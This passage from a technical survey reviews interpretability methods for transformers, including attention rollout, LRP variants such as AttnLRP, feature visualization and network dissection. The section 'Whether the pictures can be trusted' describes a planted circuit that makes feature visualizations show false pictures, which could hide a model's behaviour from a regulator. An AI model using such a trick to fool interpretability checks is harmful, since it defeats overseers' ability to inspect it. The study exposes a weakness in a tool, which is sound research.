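|---|---|---|---|
| C, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P, layer 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Q, layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final class token is half C and half P, both taken from the first layer's output. Its rollout is 0.5 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Q's rollout score is 0.3, of which 0.2 came through P, even though its raw attention weight in the second layer is 0.

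Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared these effects with the attention maps for 2,000 sentences. The final layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the effects, and rollout had 0.71. On DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and the correlations were much lower, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. However, gradients are themselves a poor measure of a word's influence in a transformer.

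Rollout worked on images without changes, and Dosovitskiy et al. used it in the original ViT paper. But it leaves out the value vectors and the MLP layers, and it assumes that every attention layer contributes as much as the residual stream it adds to. It also gives the same map for every class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the explanation of "cat" is identical to the explanation of "dog".

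### Combining relevance with gradients

Chefer and colleagues published their method in December 2020, two months after the ViT paper. They use LRP to compute the relevance R of every attention weight, and rescale the shares at skip connections and matrix products so that the total is conserved and neither branch can explode. They then multiply R, entry by entry, by the gradient ∇A of the class score with respect to the attention weights. For each block, they keep the positive results, average them over the heads and add the identity:

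Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Multiplying the Ā matrices from all the blocks, as in rollout, gives the final map. Because the gradient is computed for a particular class, the map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog".

Chefer and colleagues compared thresholded maps from a base-size ViT with object outlines in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. They scored each method by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between two regions divided by their combined area, averaged over pictures. Their method scored 62.0%, compared with 57.9% for the partial form of LRP from 2019 and 55.4% for rollout. Ordinary LRP scored 32.9%, so carrying the old rules over to a transformer did not work.

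They also blacked out pixels from the highest-rated to the lowest and tracked the model's accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly, giving a small area under the curve. The areas were 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout and 41.9 for ordinary LRP. When they removed the lowest-rated pixels first, where a larger area is better, their method beat rollout by only about one point, 54.2 to 53.1. Most of the improvement seems to come from combining relevance with gradients rather than from multiplying the blocks together, since a version that used only the last block still scored 59.9% on the outlines.

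In 2021 the same three researchers extended the approach to models with other types of attention. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists these as co-attention, which links two inputs such as a picture and a caption, and the attention between an encoder and a decoder. The new version dropped LRP and multiplied the gradient by the attention weights. It was simpler and became a standard baseline. Like rollout, it assigns only positive values, so it can't show that part of a picture counted against a class.

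### Conservative propagation

In February 2022, Ali and colleagues took a different approach, treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear, as in a CNN, and multiplying inputs by gradients approximately conserves the score. Implementing this requires adding a "detach" command at each of these points to stop the gradient there.

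In the product of 0.5 and 4, the value (4) now receives all the relevance of 2. The matching scores receive none, even when the softmax is not saturated, so the method can show which tokens supplied the information but not why a head attended to them.

Most of the tests used text. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, Ali and colleagues started from an empty sentence and added words in order of relevance, measuring how quickly the model recovered the correct answer. Their method scored 0.908, compared with 0.847 for plain gradient times input, 0.821 for Chefer's 2021 method, 0.713 for rollout and 0.664 for a random order. The only image test used handwritten digits cut into irregular patches and turned into graphs. The new rules raised the score there only slightly, from 0.942 to 0.948. Chefer's 2021 method scored 0.426 and rollout 0.358, not far above the 0.324 for a random order.

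### AttnLRP

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) wanted relevance to reach the matching scores as well. Earlier attempts to pass it through the softmax had been unstable. When they tried two of the older rules on the language model LLaMA 2, relevance values reached about 10¹⁵, while values from their own method stayed between −4 and 4.

AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, which prevents the doubling. It passes relevance through the division in layer normalization unchanged, which has the same effect as Ali's constant divisor. For the softmax, it approximates the function by a straight line at the current input, which gives the rule

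R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σₖ R(aₖ))

The approximation has a constant term, and this term absorbs whatever relevance the matching scores don't receive.

In the dog example, the rule assigns half of the head's contribution of 4 to the value and half to the attention weight. Of the attention weight's 2, the matching score receives 10 × (2 − 0.99995 × 2), or about 0.001, and almost all the rest goes to the constant. A matching score that is decisive but saturated therefore still receives almost no credit. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this limit and note that the value still receives its half inside an attention layer. The rule helps when the softmax is not saturated and several tokens compete for attention.

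The main test of AttnLRP removed parts of the input from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order. The faithfulness score is the area between the two resulting curves, so higher is better. On ViT-B/16, with 3,200 ImageNet images, AttnLRP scored 6.19. KernelSHAP, a slow method that repeatedly hides regions of the image, scored 4.71, Chefer's 2021 method scored 2.60, and Ali's scored 2.53.

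Little of this gain on ViTs comes from the new attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues also used the γ-rule in the linear layers, which reduces noise by favouring contributions with the same sign as the output. Adding the γ-rule to Ali's method raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP. For standard ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax, as Ali's method does, when speed matters.

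The attention rules matter more on language models. When LLaMA 2 predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 9.79 for Chefer's method and 7.85 for Ali's. In a question-answering test on Mixtral, a larger model that routes each token through selected subnetworks, the token AttnLRP rated highest was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 91% for Chefer's 2021 method and 50% for Ali's.

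AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model. Achtibat and colleagues used this on Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". When they switched off a relevant neuron that responds to cold and amplified another that responds to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This is a single demonstration, but unlike a heat map alone, it tests the relevance values by intervening in the model.

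### LibraGrad and the conflicting rankings

Mehri and colleagues argue that transformers don't need attribution methods of their own if their gradients are corrected. Their method, LibraGrad, treats attention weights and normalization divisors as constants, as Ali and colleagues did. It adds similar corrections for GELU and for gated layers, which multiply two branches together. Any gradient method, including Grad-CAM, can then use the corrected gradients. The best results came from FullGrad+, which sums the input-times-gradient maps from every layer and the contributions of the biases.

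They tested the corrections by removing the highest-rated parts of 1,000 ImageNet images and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. On the base-size ViT, the correction raised FullGrad+'s score from 44.2 to 63.1 and that of a Grad-CAM variant from 45.6 to 61.4. Across seven other models, FullGrad+'s average score rose from 40.6 to 64.2.

The correction to layer normalization mattered most. Much of the trouble with gradient maps came from the way transformers normalize their activations, not only from attention. On EVA2-S, another vision transformer, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with every correction, 65.2 without the attention correction, and 49.9 without the normalization correction. The GELU correction made almost no difference. Ali and colleagues had found the same pattern on film reviews, where fixing only normalization raised the score from 0.847 to 0.907 and fixing only attention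 raised it to 0.855. LibraGrad also improved maps for MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention.

Two comparisons from 2024, both on base-size ViTs, disagree about which methods work. Higher is better in both columns, but the scales differ.

| Method | Achtibat and colleagues, area between removal curves | Mehri and colleagues, removing highest-rated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 | 26.5 |
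| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 34.4 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 35.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 35.4 |
| Ali's method | 2.53 | 33.3 |
| Chefer's 2021 method | 2.60 | 58.2 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 38.5 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | not tested | 63.1 |

AttnLRP is far ahead of Chefer's method in one test and far behind it in the other. Different settings may explain part of this disagreement. AttnLRP's strength on ViTs depends heavily on the γ-rule, and Achtibat and colleagues say that γ has to be tuned to each model and dataset. A comparison that omitted the rule or used a poor value of γ would make AttnLRP look much worse. Each team was also testing its own method, so it had more reason to tune that one than the others. Neither ranking is reliable enough to identify the best method for ViTs, although both put plain gradients and rollout well below the leaders.

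### Relevance for positions

Some of the relevance that reaches a ViT's input belongs to the position embeddings rather than the patch content. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods discard this share. If a coordinate contains 3 from the patch and 1 from the position embedding, their rule assigns a quarter of its relevance to the position. For rotary encodings, which many language models use to mark positions inside every attention layer, their method passes relevance back through the matching scores.

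They added these rules to AttnLRP and tested them on three sizes of DeiT, a ViT trained with a more data-efficient recipe. The mean intersection over union with object outlines rose from 50.1% to 51.4% on the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% on the smallest. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve improved by an average of 3.97 points. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the new method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

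On LLaMA 3, position relevance alone scored 0.374 in a multiple-choice test, compared with 0.365 for ordinary AttnLRP and 0.377 for the two combined. Bakish and colleagues conclude that positions carry a large part of the signal. On DeiT, position-only maps also looked about as good as AttnLRP's, but a simpler explanation is that both maps use the same backward signal, multiplied by the position embedding in one case and by the patch's content in the other, so they should have some similarity.

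### Whether attention weights explain anything

Researchers added gradients and relevance to attention partly in response to a dispute that began with text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that attention weights often disagree with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the learned weights aren't meaningless just because other weights would also work.

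The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. In later work, Abnar and Zuidema cite the reply for the view that attention can offer meaningful interpretations, while Achtibat and colleagues cite it for the view that attention alone can't account for a model's behaviour.

On ViTs, attention weights clearly contain some information about what the model used. Rollout beat a random map in both tests in the table above, and in Mehri's test the raw weights scored 44.6, better than rollout and AttnLRP. But the weights don't show what the information contributed to a particular class. Chefer's 2021 method did much better than rollout in both tests by adding gradients.

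By 2026, even researchers who worked with attention maps made limited claims for them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) studies how rollout spreads attention across tokens and states that it does not treat attention as an explanation of predictions. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* also warns that an attention map is not automatically an explanation. The narrower claim that attention weights are evidence of where information moved has held up better.

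### Use on language models

LRP began as a tool for image classifiers, but much of the recent work on it concerns language models. Bakish and colleagues treated AttnLRP as the state of the art in 2025. AttnLRP's code library, LXT, supports both language models and ViTs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that early LRP implementations for transformers didn't redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

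Researchers also use relevance to study a model's internals instead of drawing heat maps over its input. RelP uses it to find circuits in language models, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes outputs to a model's components. Outside language, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a backward pass modelled on AttnLRP to forecasting models.

Relevance values still need checking against interventions. As its title indicates, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) concerns cases where relevance differs from the effect of removing part of the input.

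### The cost of tying rules to an architecture

Many of these methods depend on architectural details that other models may not share. Mehri and colleagues couldn't run raw attention, rollout or Chefer's 2021 method on the image-text model SigLIP because it has no class token. Bakish and colleagues needed different rules for different ways of encoding position.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this dependence by writing rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers. Its method, DynamicLRP, passes relevance through the graph of operations that software already builds to compute gradients. A new architecture needs new rules only where it uses an operation the method doesn't cover.

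AttnLRP's published rules are for softmax attention, and none are specifically for the windowed attention in Swin or the linear attention in EfficientViT. Windowed attention still uses a softmax, so the same arithmetic should work within each window, but someone has to adapt the code and test it. Linear attention has no softmax, so AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't apply, and the other rules would have to be rederived for linear attention.

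## Feature visualization

Feature visualization produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen unit, to show what that unit responds to, whereas an attribution map explains one output for one picture. Like a gradient map, it needs only a differentiable network, so the old code could run on a ViT with little change, but the results were mostly noise. Researchers did not publish good pictures of a ViT's inner units until December 2022, 26 months after the ViT paper. They got them by changing both the constraints on the picture and the units they targeted.

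### Optimizing a picture

Let a(x) be the activation of a unit on picture x. The method starts from random noise, holds the network's weights fixed, and repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed the version that most later work builds on, using InceptionV1. Their target could be a neuron at one position, a channel summed over all positions, a whole layer or a class. For classes, they used the score before the softmax, because the easiest way to raise a softmax probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

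Searching a dataset for photographs that activate the unit is simpler than optimizing a picture, but photographs also contain things that don't cause the activation. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a bird against the sky, the unit may be responding to either the bird or the sky. An optimized picture should contain only what raises the activation.

Without constraints, however, the optimized picture fills up with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, but they thought layers that skip positions were an important part of the cause. Suppose a layer reads every second pixel in a row. Stripes one pixel wide (1, 0, 1, 0) can put a 1 at every pixel it reads, so they have the same effect as a solid white area. If the picture moves by one pixel, the layer reads only zeros, whereas what it reads from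 a shape 20 pixels wide barely changes.

Jitter, which shifts the picture by a random amount before each step, suppresses fine stripes because they raise the activation in some steps and lower it in others, while broad shapes keep building up. Small random rotations and changes of scale work in a similar way. Blurring the picture or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels can also help, but this weakens genuine edges too. Restricting the search to pictures that a separate generative model can produce gives the most realistic results, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

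Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also optimized the picture's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. They rescaled the waves to have equal energy, which makes broad patterns easier to build up. Their full procedure took 2,560 steps. At each step, they shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

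Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the article, describes what the pictures showed in InceptionV1: edges in the first layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. Some units were harder to interpret. When the team generated several different pictures for one unit, they got cats, foxes and cars. They also visualized random combinations of units, which often looked interpretable, but less often than single units did. One would expect this difference if the network has a privileged basis, and it became important when researchers had to choose what to visualize in a transformer.

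### The first results on vision transformers

In *Plug-In Inversion* (January 2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues produced pictures of a ViT's output classes, which they believed nobody had done before. Their method used one set of random alterations for every architecture, whereas earlier methods needed constraints tuned to each network.

In December, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, extended this approach to units inside the network. For neuron i in a given layer, they maximized

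Σₖ [ Σₚ fᵢ(p, aₖ(x)) − λ · TV(aₖ(x)) ]

Here fᵢ(p, x) is the neuron's activation at patch p, and summing it over patches corresponds to summing a CNN channel over its positions. TV is total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each aₖ is a random alteration of the picture, and every step used eight. Each alteration shifted the picture by up to 32 pixels, rescaled and offset each colour channel, and added random noise to every pixel. The paper calls the last operation "Gaussian smoothing", although it does not blur the picture. The noise faded to zero over the 400 steps. Generating a picture took at most 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

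Most of the experiments used ViT-B/16, whose attention layers compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key measures how well the two match. Queries, keys and values each have 768 coordinates per token across the 12 heads. When Ghiasi and colleagues optimized images for single coordinates, they got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep blocks. They got recognizable images when they instead targeted the 3,072 neurons of the MLP layer, just after the GELU.

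They displayed each picture next to the photographs that most activated the neuron and a map of where it was active. The picture for one neuron in layer 5 looked like gravel. The validation photograph that most activated this neuron showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the road but not on the lizard. Across the network, the pictures progressed from edges and textures to whole objects, as in InceptionV1.

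The team applied the method to 38 models, including DeiT, Swin and several that combine convolution with attention. In versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, they also found neurons that seemed to respond to broader ideas. The photographs for one neuron included skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. The researchers inferred these ideas from a handful of images, so the evidence for them is weaker than the pictures of textures and objects.

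### Why the attention vectors gave noise

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the failure to width. They suggest that a ViT packs so much information into 768 numbers that each number has to represent many unrelated features, while 3,072 neurons are enough to keep features separate. They did not test this explanation, since the layers they compared differ in several ways and they never varied width alone.

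Visualizing a single coordinate of a query, key or value may also give a meaningless picture, however many coordinates there are, because these vectors have no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one because of the GELU. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every dot product the same, and a similar rotation works for values because the next operation on them is linear.

The evidence for the width explanation is mixed. Ghiasi and colleagues also visualized the inputs to the attention layers, which are 768 numbers wide as well. These pictures were roughly meaningful in early blocks and got worse with depth, which fits the explanation if deeper blocks represent more features. But they also report success visualizing features in DeiT-tiny, whose tokens have only 192 numbers and whose MLP layers therefore have 768 neurons. So 768 dimensions can apparently be enough when a GELU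 acts on them, although such a small model may also represent fewer features. Training otherwise identical ViTs with narrower MLP layers would be a cleaner test.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) has a similar problem. It applied a Fourier-based method to three CNNs and to ViT-B/16, where it targeted single coordinates of the token vectors between blocks. It found fine textures in the first layers and more complex, spread-out patterns by the fifth, and it attributes the spread to global attention. The choice of target may also have contributed, since the residual stream has no privileged basis and a single coordinate may therefore have no clear meaning. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the images for the ViT's output classes were diffuse too, and a class score has a definite meaning in any network.

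### The class token and the last block

The map that highlighted the gravel road is readable only because each token still corresponds to its own image patch. Ghiasi and colleagues found that this held in every block of ViT-B/16 except the last, where the maps became nearly uniform. They ran two experiments to find out what the last block does.

In the first experiment, they kept the class token out of the first 11 blocks, so the patches could attend only to one another. They then inserted it at the twelfth block with a constant value, obtained by running the network on the class token alone. The altered network classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly, compared with 84.20% for the normal one. The class token can therefore collect most of the information needed for classification in a single block.

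In the second experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final linear layer, trained on the class token, to the patch tokens without retraining it. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patches and reached 80.16% at the best position. They conclude that the last block works like the average pooling at the end of a CNN, leaving roughly the same information in every token.

The experiment shows that every final token carries information about the class, which supports the comparison with pooling but not the claim that the tokens hold identical information. A token could carry class information and still retain details of its own patch, as Raghu and colleagues had found. *Understanding Transformer-based Vision Models through Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that tokens do retain these details. Rathjens and colleagues trained inverse networks to reconstruct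 pictures from the output of ViT-B/16's encoder, and the reconstructions kept fine detail. When they replaced 20% of the tokens with noise, the damage stayed within the corresponding patches, which would be hard to explain if all the tokens held the same information.

Rathjens and colleagues also ran nearly the reverse of the class-token experiment. They removed attention among the patches, let only the class token gather information from them, and fine-tuned the model. It reached about 69% accuracy, versus the standard model's 76%. A ViT can thus do much of its classification either with patches exchanging information first or with the class token collecting it directly.

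Inverse networks show what information a layer retains, whereas feature visualization shows what activates a unit. They can reveal differences between models that a heat map would miss. Researchers recoloured a stop sign green and passed the image through DETR, an object detector that combines a CNN with a transformer. The sign was red again in reconstructions from deeper stages, while reconstructions from ViT-B/16 kept the false colour.

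### MACO and VITAL

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, examined why the 2017 recipe fails on ViTs. The images they generated with it for a ViT's classes had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They had not seen this with older CNNs such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not fix it.

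Their method, MACO, limits the fine patterns directly. The Fourier transform gives each wave a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. The optimization can move fine detail around but can't add more of it. The only other aids are random crops and added noise.

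To see whether the pictures showed the intended class, Fel and colleagues gave them to six other classifiers. The classifiers recognized between 48% and 84% of the pictures MACO made for the ViT, compared with 25% to 62% of those made with the 2017 recipe. On another ViT, MACO's pictures raised the class score to about 5. Removing the crops and noise raised it to nearly 12 but made the pictures less natural. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network relies on may sometimes require an unnatural picture, which MACO would suppress. They didn't compare MACO with the December 2022 method, which already worked for ViTs, so it is unclear how much MACO improved on it.

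*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with real pictures of a class, or real patches that strongly activate a unit, and records how each channel's activations are distributed in several layers. Instead of maximizing an activation, it then optimizes a new picture until its activations have similar distributions. Suppose a channel for eyes is strongly active at 2% of positions in photographs of dogs. A picture covered in eyes might strongly activate it at 40%, and the method would penalize the difference. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights activations by LRP relevance, so that the grass behind an animal doesn't end up in the picture of a unit for ears.

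Görgün and colleagues tested class pictures on CLIP, which was not used to make them. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP's top prediction was the intended class.

| Network | 2017 recipe | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
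| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The 2017 recipe worked about as badly on these CNNs as on the ViTs. All three CNNs are deeper than InceptionV1, so much of the trouble researchers had with transformers probably came from the depth and size of modern networks rather than from attention.

VITAL's large lead comes partly from the scoring method. Scoring by CLIP's guesses favors pictures that resemble typical members of a class, and VITAL models its pictures on real members. On ViT-L/16, its pictures even scored higher than photographs. Because VITAL's pictures are closer to real images, they can also show features that merely accompany the cause of an activation, as real images do. The relevance weights are meant to prevent this, but Görgün and colleagues leave the use of AttnLRP on ViTs to future work. In both teams' tests with people, participants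 did better with the new pictures than with the older ones, but in Fel's study the ViT remained harder to interpret than the two CNNs.

### Whether the pictures can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make its visualizations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Let F be a unit for feathers, D a unit for donuts, and E a classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized picture. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

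B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut during feature visualization. A classifier detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimized picture, and the unit switches between copying a feather unit and copying a donut unit. The two kinds of input are easy to tell apart, and the classifier was right 99.5% of the time. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer a false picture, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. They warn that a company could use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator.

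Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for visualizations were no more similar to those for photographs of the same class than the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

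The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two photographs of aeroplanes usually share a sky as well as wings, so a visualization that correctly showed only the wings would be rated less similar because it left out the sky. The test also covers only the class units of one CNN. But backgrounds alone can't easily explain why there was no extra similarity at all in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

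Their third argument is mathematical. Feature visualization searches for the input that activates a unit most, but one can infer very little about a function's other values from its maximum and minimum. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for any unit in a neural network, there is another with the same maximum and minimum whose activation can be predicted from those two values no better than by guessing their midpoint. The proof rules out a guarantee that feature visualization will predict how units behave in arbitrary networks. It doesn't show that units in trained networks are this unpredictable, and a finite set of example photographs can't provide such a guarantee either.

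Supporters of the method had mostly made weaker claims than the ones these results refute. The 2017 article already stated that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding alone, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as a complement to other methods. Geirhos and colleagues themselves accept it for exploration if something else confirms the result. Ghiasi and colleagues had worked this way. They noticed that pictures from ViTs had better backgrounds than those from CNNs, then masked the main object in ImageNet photographs and measured the loss of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the first five guesses). ViT-B/16 kept 32% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19%. The finding rests on the masking test, so it would hold even if the pictures were misleading.

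VITAL avoids part of the mathematical objection because it does not maximize activations. Görgün and colleagues also compared activations near the output for generated pictures and photographs of five dog breeds. VITAL's pictures fell among the photographs of the same breeds, while those from the 2017 method all fell at a single point away from the photographs. This is weaker evidence than it would be for other methods, because VITAL optimizes its pictures to produce activations similar to those of photographs.

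### Optimizing text

Gradient ascent doesn't apply directly to text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. A language model does convert each token to a vector that gradients can move, but the vector usually ends up between tokens, and the nearest real token may hardly activate the neuron. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that a 2018 attempt on the language model BERT failed, while another attempt had moderate success on smaller models.

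Their own method borrows from attacks that search for text to make a chatbot misbehave. It tries only real tokens and uses the gradient to decide which ones to try. For a prompt t, it maximizes

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f is the neuron's activation and H is the text's average cross-entropy, which is lower for more fluent text. The search keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different λ. In every round, the gradient selects 512 promising tokens for each position, and the program makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token. It then keeps the best of the 256 candidates for each λ. A search of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

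Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that strongly activate individual neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found that the neuron responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" activated it even more. The best prompts with ordinary levels of fluency activated the neuron somewhat more than anything in 500 million tokens of real text.

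But the results were uneven. Across 60 searches for the same neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. At activations below 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated things, which a search for the maximum doesn't show. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most had no clear theme. Thompson and colleagues also searched for text that pushed the residual stream in random directions. When they allowed only fairly fluent prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than optimization.

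For language models, collecting real text that activates a neuron became more common than optimizing an input. One pass through a large dataset can find examples for thousands of neurons, while optimization has to start again for each one. Real text also shows what activates a neuron moderately, if researchers look beyond the top few examples. However, this method misses rare triggers, such as the misspelling "exmaple".

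*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies features in ViTs by showing the individual patches that activate them most, a practice adopted from work on language models. Early-layer features often respond to only one or a few patches in an image, so a whole photograph would show little about what activates them.

### The software

The 2017 recipe spread through Lucid, a library for Google's TensorFlow software. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced Lucid's release along with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser. OpenAI Microscope, a website launched in 2020, offered ready-made pictures of the units in InceptionV1 and seven other networks, all of them CNNs. Parts of Lucid carried over to transformers through Xplique, a newer library based on it, which Fel and colleagues used to run their comparisons on ViTs.

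Many researchers had meanwhile moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and Lucent, a 2021 port of Lucid, made the recipe and InceptionV1 available there. The port contained an error in InceptionV1's local response normalization layers, which scale down a unit's activation when nearby channels are active at the same position. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, compared the ported network with the original and found that small differences in these layers significantly changed the model's behaviour. Gorton corrected them before studying the network's curve detectors and submitted the fix to Lucent.

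Anyone who used the uncorrected port was therefore studying a slightly different network from the one the circuits project had described. Moving the network to new software was enough to cause the difference, even with the same architecture and learned weights, and the pictures alone showed no obvious sign of a problem.

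## Network dissection and automatic labels for neurons

Feature visualization produces a picture for each unit, which a person must then interpret. Network dissection instead assigns each unit a word by finding the labelled concept that best matches where the unit is active. This requires spatial maps and units that are individually meaningful. ViTs have spatial maps, but only some of their layers have such units. Network dissection's successors don't need spatial maps, so they ran on transformers with almost no changes.

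### Matching units to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) first merged several collections of labelled photographs into one, called Broden. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. The others mark individual pixels, and a pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg can count as "cat", "leg" and "black".

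They ran every picture through a CNN and recorded each unit's activation map. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every picture. They then enlarged the maps to the size of the labels and marked the areas above the threshold. This gives a mask Mₖ(x) for unit k on picture x, which they compared with the mask L꜀(x) of pixels labelled with concept c:

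IoU(k,c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The score is intersection over union, with pixel counts added up over the whole dataset before dividing. Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels in the pictures with object labels. Pixels labelled "dog" cover 120,000, and 20,000 of these lie inside the unit's masks. The union is 50,000 + 120,000 − 20,000 = 150,000 pixels, so the score is 20,000/150,000, or 0.13, and the unit counts as a dog detector. If "cat" covers 60,000 pixels and shares 4,000 with the unit, its score is 4,000/106,000, or 0.038, just below the cutoff.

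High scores are often impossible, so a threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. The masks cover only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a unit can't score above 0.1 even if it fires only on that concept.

Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the labels for units in AlexNet, an early CNN, including only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few words for simple patterns. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, while the last layer had more detectors for objects and parts.

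### The rotation experiment

Labelling single units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than other directions in the layer. Szegedy and others had reported in 2013 that random combinations of units were just as interpretable. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They applied a random rotation Q to the layer's output f(x), giving Qf(x), and applied network dissection to the rotated coordinates. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can reverse it.

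A full rotation of the layer's axes reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. The interpretable units therefore depended on the particular axes the network had learned, as expected in a layer with a privileged basis.

A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, so it resembles the rotated AlexNet, and dissecting its coordinates should find few concepts. The rotated AlexNet still had 20% as many concept detectors as the original, because some arbitrary directions match a concept anyway. A few well-labelled coordinates in a residual stream therefore would not show that its axes are special. To test that, a researcher would have to rotate the stream, label it again and compare the counts. MLP neurons are safer to dissect because they do have a privileged basis.

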